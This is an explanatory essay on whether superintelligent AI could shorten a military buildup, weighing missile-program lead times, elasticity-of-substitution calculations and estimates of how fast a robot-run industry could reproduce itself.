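# Whether superintelligent design can replace physical capital and time in a military buildup

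## What a military buildup needs and what the two sides claim

A military buildup is a rapid expansion of a state's weapons, ammunition stocks and forces. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) explains that turning defense spending into military output requires contracting, qualified suppliers, specialized labor, production capacity, certification, testing and delivery. Each takes time, and researchers disagree about how much of that time advanced AI could remove.

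Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive work, including engineering and management. Some AI-risk researchers expect it to speed up factory construction and weapons development so much that the first state to have it could outproduce every rival within a few years. Many defense and industrial analysts reply that tooling, materials, explosives, tests and skilled labor take time that greater intelligence cannot eliminate. The two sides disagree mainly about throughput, the physical output a production system delivers per unit of time, such as missiles a year. Throughput depends on physical capital, the stock of plants, machines, tooling and infrastructure used in production.

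### One missile from idea to stockpile

The US Army's Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) is a ballistic missile that soldiers fire from rocket launchers the Army already owns. Developing such a weapon begins with research to establish whether a propellant or guidance method works. Engineers then settle on a design and build prototypes, which crews fire on a test range. Next, the manufacturer acquires tooling (molds, fixtures and test stands made for that missile), orders materials and parts, and works up to a steady planned output, called rate production. Delivery to units and depots comes last. In practice, the steps overlap, and a failed test sends engineers back to an earlier one.

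PrSM was first test-fired on 10 December 2019, according to the trade outlet Defence Industry Europe, and in 2021 the Army added a faster route for fielding early missiles. The Army received the first of those in September 2023, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Regular production needed its own approval. Defense Daily's *Army Approves Officially Transitioning PrSM Inc. 1 Into Production Phase* mentions a production qualification test and a contract of nearly $5 billion among the steps before it. Ames (2025), in *Precision Strike Missile Increment 1 Achieves Milestone C Approval*, dates the approval to 2 July 2025, more than five and a half years after the first firing.

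Testing continued in September 2025, when soldiers fired four missiles in New Mexico. The U.S. Army's *Soldiers Complete Successful Flight Test Series* reported that the missiles met all objectives for range, trajectory and accuracy. But GAO reported that failures in the first phase of operational testing delayed the decision on full-rate production by six months, though the program has since overcome them. GAO had also warned that programs that design and produce at the same time, as PrSM does, run a higher risk of delay.

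By July 2026 the program had delivered nearly 100 missiles and planned more than 800 through fiscal year 2030. The Army plans to buy 3,986, according to Defence Industry Europe. Going from 100 to 800 by September 2030 requires about 165 missiles a year, and at that pace the full order would take more than twenty years. The real pace should be higher, because 800 is a minimum and Lockheed Martin's *PrSM Media Kit* describes a framework agreement that, together with the 2025 contract, will quadruple production capacity. Even so, an AI that designed this missile overnight would have saved several years only at the start, and the Army would still have to wait for the factory to produce the missiles.

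Other programs take longer to make even a first delivery. According to GAO, the Defense Department's major acquisition programs take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

### What fills a lead time

The time from order to delivery is called the lead time. It has four parts, and superintelligence would act differently on each.

Decision time goes on planning, contracting, budgeting and permits. One case suggests that this time is harder to remove than it seems, although much of it looks like pure thinking. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* records that the Army ordered launchers for its third hypersonic missile battery six months late because a continuing resolution (a stopgap budget law) had delayed the funds. Faster analysis would not have brought the money forward, since only Congress could do that. However, the program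 expected the late order to have no effect on its fielding goal. The design of the battery's missile was still not final in January 2026, so launchers ordered earlier might have had no missiles to fire.

The political scientist James Fearon makes this point more generally in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Suppose an AI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. Turning it into factories and production processes still takes thousands of small choices, on which people and offices have conflicting preferences and private information. Fearon sees hard limits on how well any procedure can combine those preferences and that information into collective action. His argument is strong for governments that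 keep making decisions as they do now, but weaker for a government that hands the choices to machines or suspends its normal rules in an emergency.

Queue time is the wait behind earlier orders for scarce capacity. A superintelligent planner could reschedule work, find an idle supplier or redesign a part so it no longer needs the busiest machine. If that machine already runs around the clock and has no substitute, only adding another one will shorten the queue. Superintelligence might even lengthen queues at first. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is one of the most confident writers on the fast side. Yet in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he expects investors in an automation boom to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods to rise for a while.

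Process time is the time workers and machines spend making an item, including casting, curing and welding. A given method has a minimum duration, but a better method may have a much shorter one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions* quotes a description of propulsion systems by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a "notorious bottleneck in missile manufacturing". It reports that DARPA is looking for technologies to cut production from months to days and "potentially hours". No factory has yet achieved this goal.

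*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) bears on how far the minimum time for a buildup could fall. The paper examines how long each generation of AI needs to produce a better one. It concludes that this time is very unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of improvement seems likely to include some step that takes a minimum amount of time. Growth would then speed up only until the time per generation reached that minimum, and would continue at a high but limited rate. The argument concerns AI research, but it should apply with at least equal force to work that involves furnaces and rocket propellant.

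The last part is qualification, the tests and approvals that a component, material, supplier or weapon must pass before military use. Qualification can hold up finished work for years. The Navy planned the first deliveries of its AARGM-ER, an air-launched missile for attacking air defenses, for late 2023, but GAO reports that officials now expect them in mid-2026. The program told the contractor that it would accept no missiles until qualification and flight tests had verified that they were safe and performed as expected.

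But a good share of that delay came from bad thinking. A flight test failed in February 2025 because of a software fault, which the program blamed on a lack of rigor in the contractor's development and testing. A superintelligent programmer would presumably have caught it. So intelligence can shorten qualification by improving weapons before they are tested, even if each flight test takes as long as before. But the military also has to qualify new production methods, such as a faster way to make a rocket motor, so time on the test stand could use up part of the time saved in the factory.

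### The fast view

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series Situational Awareness (June 2024) makes the best-known case that superintelligence would bring military dominance. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. Robotics would then automate labor, and robot factories would multiply. The leading state would gain better weapons and also the "production capacity to dominate in pure materiel", such as millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He acknowledges that science may have unknown limits and that many frictions could slow the process, but he thinks a decisive advantage would not require godlike advances.

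Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000. This supports the claim that better weapons win, but it is little help in judging how quickly a state can acquire them, because the coalition had already spent years developing and buying its weapons. Some of the advantages he lists, such as hacking that disables an opponent's forces, need little manufacturing, though the drones and interceptors need a great deal.

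In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe human labor as the main bottleneck to rapid industrial growth, and say this bottleneck "melts away" once AI can run the robots. Output could then double every few years or even months. They also estimate a lead time of around one to three years for new power plants and high-tech factories, leaving permits aside. Doubling within months would therefore require much faster construction or much more output from existing plants.

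Binder assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, only artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He uses US data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. He concludes that in a military buildup, a side with a two-year head start would have four times the production of its rival.

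The conclusion depends heavily on the doubling time. If two economies start from the same size and follow the same path, but one is L years ahead, the leader's advantage is 2^(L/T), where T is the doubling time in years. A two-year lead gives a fourfold advantage if T is 1, a twofold advantage if T is 2, and only about a 1.4-fold advantage if T is 4, which a rival could offset by starting with 50% more factories. Binder himself expects the economy's overall production to take several years to double at first, since few of the robots and automated factories exist today. In the early years, a two-year lead in AI would therefore give much less than a fourfold advantage.

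Aschenbrenner's growth figure is also lower than Binder's. He thinks growth could plausibly reach tens of percent a year. At 30 percent a year, output grows about fourteenfold in a decade, while doubling every year multiplies it by about a thousand.

### The slow view

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, makes the opposing case in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He follows a weapon through much the same steps as PrSM: battlefield observation, idea, basic science, design, prototype, test and factory production. He argues that skilled human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every step. In his view, AGI would make it relatively abundant, and value would shift to what is still scarce, namely physical laboratories, production lines, test ranges and networks that bring data back from combat.

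He argues that an AI might propose a revolutionary material, but a laboratory has to make it and measure it, because even a very good reasoner needs physical data to correct its predictions. He adds that test capacity limits how many designs a military can confirm, and that factories have to rebuild assembly lines, find raw materials and hire skilled tradespeople. Feedback from the front matters, he says, because enemies adapt. His example is the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter with disappointing range and altitude performance until engineers, acting on pilots' reports, fitted the Merlin engine.

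Lavelle thinks AGI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, and he wants the United States to build flexible factories and test sites now so that it can take advantage. He and Binder disagree less than it first appears, and much of their disagreement is about robots. Lavelle calls general-purpose robots clumsy at many of the tasks that high-grade military hardware requires. Binder answers that the hardware has been good enough for decades, since industrial arms have long exceeded human precision and strength, and that AGI would supply the sight and judgment they lacked. If Binder is right, the scarcity that Lavelle describes is real but temporary, because robots can build more laboratories and production lines. However, Binder's calculation covers industrial output in general and does not model the tests a new weapon needs before its first use.

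Fearon is closer to Lavelle but concedes one point to the other side. He expects physics, engineering, production processes and training to delay the use of AI-generated ideas. He therefore suggests that the most important military effects of AGI may go to whichever state first makes its defense industry radically more efficient, which he regards as mainly a test of government and society. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Jim Mitre (2025) touches on production only by noting that AGI could upset the balance between precision and mass.

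### Arrival, automation and growth

Whether superintelligence will arrive, whether it can automate physical work, and how fast output would then grow are separate questions, and much of the confusion comes from merging them. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He calls this the "digital-only" version of AGI and takes no position on the pace of robotics. Binder sets aside whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050 and asks what factories would do afterwards.

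Even if superintelligence arrives, it is unclear whether it could automate physical work, and current systems provide only partial evidence. Binder reports that, as of August 2026, AI models can run robot arms and fly drones, and robots trained on recordings of human operators can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He also judges that current AI is not close to AGI, so it cannot yet do all the work of designing and building a weapon.

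Even with perfect robots, the question of how fast production could grow would remain, because robot welders would still need steel and new missiles would still need flight tests. Those who expect fast growth have given estimates ranging from tens of percent a year to a doubling within months. Lavelle gives no growth estimate. He identifies the steps that would hold production back but does not estimate how long each would take once intelligence was plentiful.

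## How far more intelligence can replace machines and time

Lavelle expects laboratories, production lines and test ranges to stay scarce when intelligence becomes plentiful. If a country had vastly more intelligence but the same machines, its output would depend mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. When this elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output.

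### A worked example

A production function is a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. A common version keeps the elasticity constant:

Y = [a·I^ρ + (1−a)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Y is output, such as missiles a year. I is the amount of intelligence applied to design, planning and management, and K is physical capital. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much intelligence counts. If I, K and Y all start at 1, a is also the share of total cost that goes to intelligence. The elasticity of substitution is σ, and ρ is σ rewritten for use as an exponent. Suppose machines become 10 percent more expensive relative to intelligence. If firms respond by using about 5 percent more intelligence per machine, σ is 0.5. If they use about 20 percent more, σ is 2.

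Suppose a is 0.3, K stays at 1 and I rises from 1 to 1,000. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.3/1000 + 0.7), or about 1.4. The intelligence term is now close to zero, so another thousandfold increase would add almost nothing. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = I^0.3 × K^0.7, and output grows about 8-fold. At σ = 2, it grows about 100-fold.

| σ | Output with 1,000 times the intelligence | Ceiling with unlimited intelligence | Output with 1,000 times the intelligence and twice the machines |
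|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 7.9 | none | 12.9 |
| 2 | 104 | none | 110 |

At σ = 0.5, doubling the number of machines doubles output, while at σ = 2 it adds only about 6 percent. The weight a matters less than one might expect. Even if intelligence made up 60 percent of the cost, output at σ = 0.5 could rise to at most 2.5 times its original level. A superintelligence could therefore get ten times as many missiles from today's factories only if σ is about one or higher, or if the formula leaves something out.

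### The same sum for time

Suppose a 10-year weapons program consists of 4 years of thinking and 6 years of building, waiting and testing, with no overlap between the two. Thinking ten times faster would shorten the program to 6.4 years. Even instant thinking would shorten it only to 6 years, making it about 1.7 times faster. The saving would be smaller if some of the thinking happened while a factory was already making the tooling.

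Aschenbrenner expects a century's worth of progress in military technology to take less than a decade, a cut of more than 90 percent. Making thought instant in this example cuts the time by 40 percent. For that forecast to hold, either thinking must take up a far larger share of the time in today's programs than the example assumes, or intelligence must also shorten the physical work.

More intelligence can replace time to some extent. If the 6 years consist of three two-year rounds of building and testing, a design that works in the first round saves another 4 years. Engineers could also use more capital to save time, by testing several designs side by side if they have enough test ranges and prototypes.

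### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of labor or capital its marginal return. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes applying the same idea to intelligence and asking which other factors limit progress once intelligence is very high. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots.

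He lists five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and physical laws. Each has a counterpart in a missile program. Propellant takes time to cure, and engineers need flight tests to get data. Turbulent airflow is hard to predict exactly. Congress decides when the money arrives, as it did for the Army's hypersonic launchers, and chemistry limits the energy in a kilogram of propellant.

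Amodei thinks these factors will constrain AI heavily at first, but that AI will then find ways around many of them, though not around physical laws. In biology, he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. A tenfold acceleration is possible only if at most a tenth of the original time is irreducible, so his forecast depends on AI redesigning experiments as well as thinking faster about their results.

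His reasoning about biology applies better to weapons design than to weapons production. Others can copy a laboratory's discovery almost for free, but the thousandth missile needs about as much propellant as the first.

### Weak links in the economy

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this kind of limit for the whole US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They model production as a large set of essential tasks. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) set at 0.3. Machines take over a task from people when they improve enough relative to their cost. The tasks with the least output are the weak links, which limit total output however productive the other tasks become.

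Jones and Tonetti first use the model to explain past growth. Total factor productivity, the amount of output produced from a given amount of capital and labor, rose 1.2 percent a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Since capital received about 35 percent of income, this gap added roughly 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, while everything else combined reduced it slightly.

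The economists also calculate that at least 87 percent of the productivity growth would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while the existing machines kept improving. The tasks left to people would have limited the gains from better machines.

These figures are rough because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The size of the historical effect therefore depends heavily on this measurement, though the logic of weak links does not.

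For the future, they begin with an extreme case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP. Total output rises by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5. This calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out office workers who could move to factory jobs, as a country in a military buildup would surely want them to.

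Their full model lets automation speed up research, which produces better machines and more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks. Even at 10 percent growth a year, output takes about seven years to double, compared with roughly one year in Binder's fully automated economy.

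In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, and growth eventually exploded even on the historical pattern. In the March draft, σ is 0.3, and growth in the main version of that scenario instead rises very slowly toward 19 percent a year. The forecast for the next few decades changed much less. The January draft put incomes in 2060 at 19 percent above the constant-growth path, and the March draft put them at 13 percent above it. The model is therefore more informative about the next few decades than about whether growth eventually explodes.

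Weak links may also make an economy easier to damage. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that they could speed up the risks from AI while slowing its benefits, since breaking one link can do great damage. His examples are attacks on the financial system or a virology lab. By the same logic, a state with superintelligence might gain a production advantage sooner by disrupting a rival's industry than by expanding its own.

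### What measured elasticities can tell

Economists have estimated σ between labor and capital many times and almost always found values below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 survey in which Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3, as well as estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. In the worked example above, values from 0.3 to 0.7 would put the ceiling between about 1.2 and 2.3 times the original output.

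Intelligence may behave quite differently from labor, however. A worker can finish a part by hand with a file when the milling machine is busy. An AI without a robot cannot, so it may be an even poorer substitute for machines than labor is. The estimates also come from fairly small changes in wages and prices, and nobody has observed an economy in which one input became a thousand times more plentiful. Perhaps most important, they mainly describe how firms choose among methods they already know, whereas a superintelligence would look for new ones.

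Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to a talk and paper by Jones with another objection, that Jones's elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. The blogger expects general-purpose robots that work as well as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The remaining limits would be more like energy supply.

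This is a good objection to using a labor elasticity for an economy run by robots. But it replaces one σ with another, since robots still need electricity, steel and machine tools, which may also be hard to replace. The main difference is that robots can build power plants and machine tools much faster than a country can raise and train more people. The forecast therefore depends on the robots arriving on time, and the blogger's evidence for this is mostly a trend in cognitive tasks, which may not carry over to physical ones.

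### An observed case: software

In software development, researchers have measured what happens when AI makes one stage of production much faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterwards.

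Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by about 40 percent. Adding AI agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to about 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. With all the tools together, the gains shrank at each step from writing code to releasing it. Lines of code rose to about 17 times their previous level, the number of projects rose by 50 percent, and releases, the packaged versions that developers publish, rose by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI output and human effort is about 0.25.

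They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally grown, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. They could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users needed more time to find them.

The study is observational and leaves out much of the software that companies write for internal use. Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not extend to other fields. Still, the study shows that a very large gain in one kind of work can produce a small gain in finished products. It is less direct evidence about superintelligence, because the bottleneck was people reviewing code and managing releases, which a superintelligence could presumably take over. A missile factory would still need its casting pits and test stands even if a superintelligence did all the cognitive work.

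### Can intelligence change the production function?

The fast side's strongest reply is that all these calculations hold the methods of production fixed. A superintelligence could invent a missile that needs fewer machine hours, or a process that gets more from each machine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises this problem with Jones and Tonetti's model, which assumes that new ideas improve productivity across all tasks in a preset pattern. Real firms would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. Coey also doubts that parameters fitted to more than 40 years of data will stay the same once AI helps with the research. He does not offer a growth forecast, and he admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them into a model.

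One can add the reply to the formula by replacing K with B·K, where B is the useful work that each unit of capital does. If every tenfold increase in intelligence doubles B, a thousandfold increase makes B equal to 8 and raises output at σ = 0.5 by a factor of about 11 instead of 1.4. That is more than the formula gave at σ = 1 with B unchanged, so a modest ability to save capital can outweigh a low elasticity.

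Jones and Tonetti's growth accounting gives some indication of how quickly B could rise. In US private business, B fell by 1 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, partly because automation spread the available capital over more tasks. Between 1987 and 2017, it rose by only 0.1 percent a year in motor vehicles, which is probably the closest of their industries to weapons manufacturing, and by 9.5 percent a year in computers.

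Producing ten times as much from the same plant at σ = 0.5 would require B to reach about 7. At the computer industry's pace, that would take about 20 years. To reach that level in three years, B would have to nearly double every year.

This record probably understates what directed research could do. Labor was expensive throughout the period, so engineers had reason to save labor even when that took more machinery. If labor and engineering were both cheap, engineers would have reason to save machinery instead, but nobody knows how much they could save.

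Factories also have to be able to use the method. Jones and Tonetti distinguish technical progress that improves all capital from progress that improves only new capital, but set the distinction aside because it does not affect their argument. It matters a great deal for a buildup lasting a few years. Better scheduling, software and machine settings can improve an existing plant. A new way to cast rocket motors may need different molds and ovens, which someone has to build before the military can qualify the motors. B would rise enormously if DARPA achieved its aim of cutting propulsion production from months to days, or if cheaper missile designs avoided scarce parts, but only once suitable equipment was in place.

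For the fast side to be right about the first few years, at least one of three things would have to happen. Thinking could replace machines far better than labor ever has, although no measurement so far suggests it. More plausibly, a superintelligence could find ways to raise B several times over, most of which would work on existing equipment or on replacements that factories could build within months. Or robots could build new factories quickly enough that K itself grows fast, which is possible even if σ is low. At σ = 0.5 and with practically unlimited intelligence, output grows exactly as fast as capital, so self-reproducing capital would produce rapid growth even in an economy full of weak links.

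The argument for a slow buildup depends on σ being below one, which the estimates support. It also assumes that capital-saving methods take years to reach the factory floor and that capital itself keeps growing slowly. For weapons development, it assumes that most of the building and testing is hard to redesign and cannot be done in parallel. Estimates of σ cannot establish any of these further claims. If they are wrong, a low σ would only delay the leading state's advantage by a few years.

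## How fast a fully automated industry could reproduce itself

Even if intelligence is a poor substitute for machines, output can grow as fast as the stock of machines. That stock grows slowly today, partly because new factories need workers, which factories can't make. If robots did all the work, factories could build both the robots and more factories. Researchers call the resulting accelerating growth in physical production an industrial explosion.

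The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output in more capacity. This is called the Von Neumann growth rate. Binder estimated it for the United States in a 2026 series of essays, which contain the most detailed numbers supporting the case for fast growth.

### A two-sector example

The estimate starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A simple example is an economy with only machine factories and steel mills, all run by robots. Each year the mills produce $40 million of steel, and the factories use all of it to make $100 million of machines. The factories contain $75 million of machines and the mills contain $50 million.

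So $125 million of machines produce another $100 million a year. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the growth rate is:

g = 100/125 − 0.10 = 0.70 a year

The doubling time is 0.693/g (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), or about one year. This assumes that new machines start work immediately and that 60 percent of them go to the factories and 40 percent to the mills, so that the two grow at the same rate.

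If the mills instead need $250 million of machines to make the same steel, the growth rate falls to 0.21 and the doubling time rises to 3.3 years, even though the machine factories haven't changed. An estimate therefore has to include the machines used throughout the supply chain, including those used by the suppliers' suppliers.

With hundreds of sectors, the same calculation becomes a matrix equation:

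x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of every sector. For each dollar of a sector's output, A gives the materials and services it uses up, D gives the equipment it has to replace each year, and B gives the equipment and buildings it needs. For tables like these, every sector can produce a positive amount and grow at the same rate at only one value of g, called the Von Neumann growth rate.

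### Doubling in about a year

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of his series, Binder applies this equation to 398 sectors of the 2017 US economy, assuming robots and AI do all the work. His table shows how much each real-world factor slows growth. Under emergency running, every plant works around the clock except for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilization. The last column gives a theoretical maximum in which plants never stop.

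| Growth rate per year, after including each cost in turn | Emergency running | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and a move away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Excluding consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years under emergency running and in nine months at the theoretical maximum. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. Robots make little difference to the result because they are cheap compared with the labor they replace. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor day and night pays for itself in about six weeks.

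Consumption matters much more. In Binder's illustration, a standard economic model of saving lengthens the doubling time under emergency running to about 2.2 years. A state in an arms race would probably consume less than that model implies. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output after two years.

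Other rich countries have broadly similar potential. Using coarser data, Binder gets doubling times with free labor of 1.8 years for Germany, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for the United States. His 18-country comparison leaves out China because he could not find reliable data, but he expects somewhat faster growth there, since Chinese production uses more labor.

Binder points out that Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output analysis, used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that the tables describe supply chains accurately, but much weaker evidence about an economy growing by 80 percent a year, which nobody has ever observed.

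### Waiting for new capacity

A construction lag is the delay between committing resources to new capital and that capital producing output. Its effect is easiest to see in an economy with one sector. Let K be the stock of capital, and let each unit of capital make a units of new capital a year. If new capital takes τ years to start work, today's additions come from what the smaller stock of τ years ago produced:

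dK/dt = a·K(t−τ)

When capital grows steadily at rate g, the stock τ years ago was K(t)·e^(−gτ). Substituting this and dividing by K(t) gives:

g = a·e^(−gτ)

The growth rate, g, appears on both sides because the same delay forgoes more output when the economy is growing faster. With a = 0.8 a year, g is about 0.59 at a lag of half a year and about 0.38 at a lag of two years. The last column below shows what would happen if a superintelligence made all capital ten times as productive.

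| Lag τ | Doubling time, a = 0.8 | Doubling time, a = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

The tenfold improvement makes growth ten times faster if there is no lag, but less than three times faster with a two-year lag. Better machines therefore help a buildup much less unless construction also speeds up.

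Builders commit materials gradually, so Binder sets the lag in the formula to the average wait, which is about half the construction time. His main estimate uses a six-month lag for structures, which corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. He thinks robots working around the clock could build one in three to six months, which would be as fast as today's quickest large projects or faster.

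### The slow first doubling

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the mix of industries for the fastest growth. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of US output today but would make up 17 percent in that mix, and primary metals would rise from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Shifting to that mix takes time because the country needs machine tools to make more machine tools.

Binder models this transition by giving a single planner control of 71 sectors. The planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to invest, while household consumption and foreign trade stay at their current levels. If plants run at emergency rates and there are no lags, machinery and metals output double within months, but energy output takes 2.4 years to double. Energy output then takes another 1.4 years to reach four times its original level and 1.1 more to reach eight times.

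He treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything requires it. Energy production grows slowly because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Average lags of 0.3 to 0.5 years lengthen its first doubling to about four years.

A government could not shorten the doubling time much by cutting consumption. Saving more than about 70 percent of output makes no difference, because the machinery and construction industries cannot expand any faster. Tearing down houses and shops for their materials saves a few months at most. Running plants for longer hours, as in an emergency, helps far more. At today's working hours, energy output would take 4.3 years to double even without lags.

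The transition could start later than the model implies, because real investors and builders would have to learn how to run an automated economy, whereas the model's planner knows how from the first day. It could also start sooner, if much of industry has already shifted toward robots and machinery before AI can do every job.

### Cheaper equipment and older methods

All these figures assume the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when workers were expensive. Binder also calculated how much faster a robot economy could grow with a new selection of existing and historical methods. He is most confident about removing what only people need, such as offices, driver's cabs and personnel departments. Removing these and speeding up construction would shorten the doubling time to about nine and a half months, without any other changes.

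Using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner could also speed up reproduction, though this gain is less certain. A machine built to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because for nearly all of the machine's useful life the economy would be many times larger than when the machine was built. Better management and more labor-intensive production would also help.

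Some old methods would also become attractive again. Since 1947, US companies have kept replacing workers with machinery, which has more than halved the growth rate their production methods could support. If robots did the work, an old steel mill that needed many workers but little equipment could be the better choice. For each of 97 products, Binder's model picks the cheapest method from five different years. After all these changes, his central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

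These figures are much less certain than the original 1.2 years. The limits on how much cheaper each type of equipment could become are engineering guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements. Older methods also suit steel and aluminum better than the electronics in a missile. Finally, the estimate describes an economy that has already made the transition, so the slow first doubling does not shorten by the same proportion.

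Binder planned a fourth part on growth with better technology. His forum page, under the name djbinder, listed only the first three in June 2026. In July, he discussed physical speed limits and fast-reproducing organisms on Forethought's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*

### From robot factories to microscopic machines

Davidson and Hadshar discuss better technology in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect AI to direct human workers first, then robots to replace those workers, and finally very small machines to build almost anything that physics allows.

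Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways. The first compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing added about $1 of value in 2022 for every $2 of physical capital, which suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in two years. They think superhuman management could make the capital two to four times as productive, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

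The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as an average worker, could do $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this estimate to between one and two years because a growing robot population would need new factories, and building those quickly costs more. They then lower it to about a year, assuming that AI removes the cost of human thinking from robot production.

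The agreement between the two methods is less impressive than it seems. The first method reaches one year only with the assumed gain from better management, and it leaves out the mines and power plants that supply the factories. The second includes large adjustments in both directions, and Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight. The first method also does not independently support Binder, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting it.

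Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, costs follow a learning curve, falling as cumulative production rises. They estimate from the learning curves for other products that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would then take three years, the next three would take 18 months, and so on. After just under six years, there would be about 260,000 times as many robots, and their number would double in less than a week. Even in this scenario, growth would not speed up during the first three years, and the number of robots would increase only eightfold.

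The estimate for the final stage is based on a comparison with living things. Small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their size through which to absorb material. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar consider bacteria too simple to rebuild an industrial economy, so they look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, but present this as a limit on what is possible rather than a forecast.

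The comparison with rats and flies shows that physics allows a complicated object to copy itself quickly. However, a rat eats food that other organisms have already made, and a machine that mined its own metal and made its own chips would have to do much more. Industrial replicators would also have to stop copying themselves and build power stations or missiles, whereas rats and flies only make more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the machines could follow built-in instincts or take instructions from AI, but nobody has shown how either would work.

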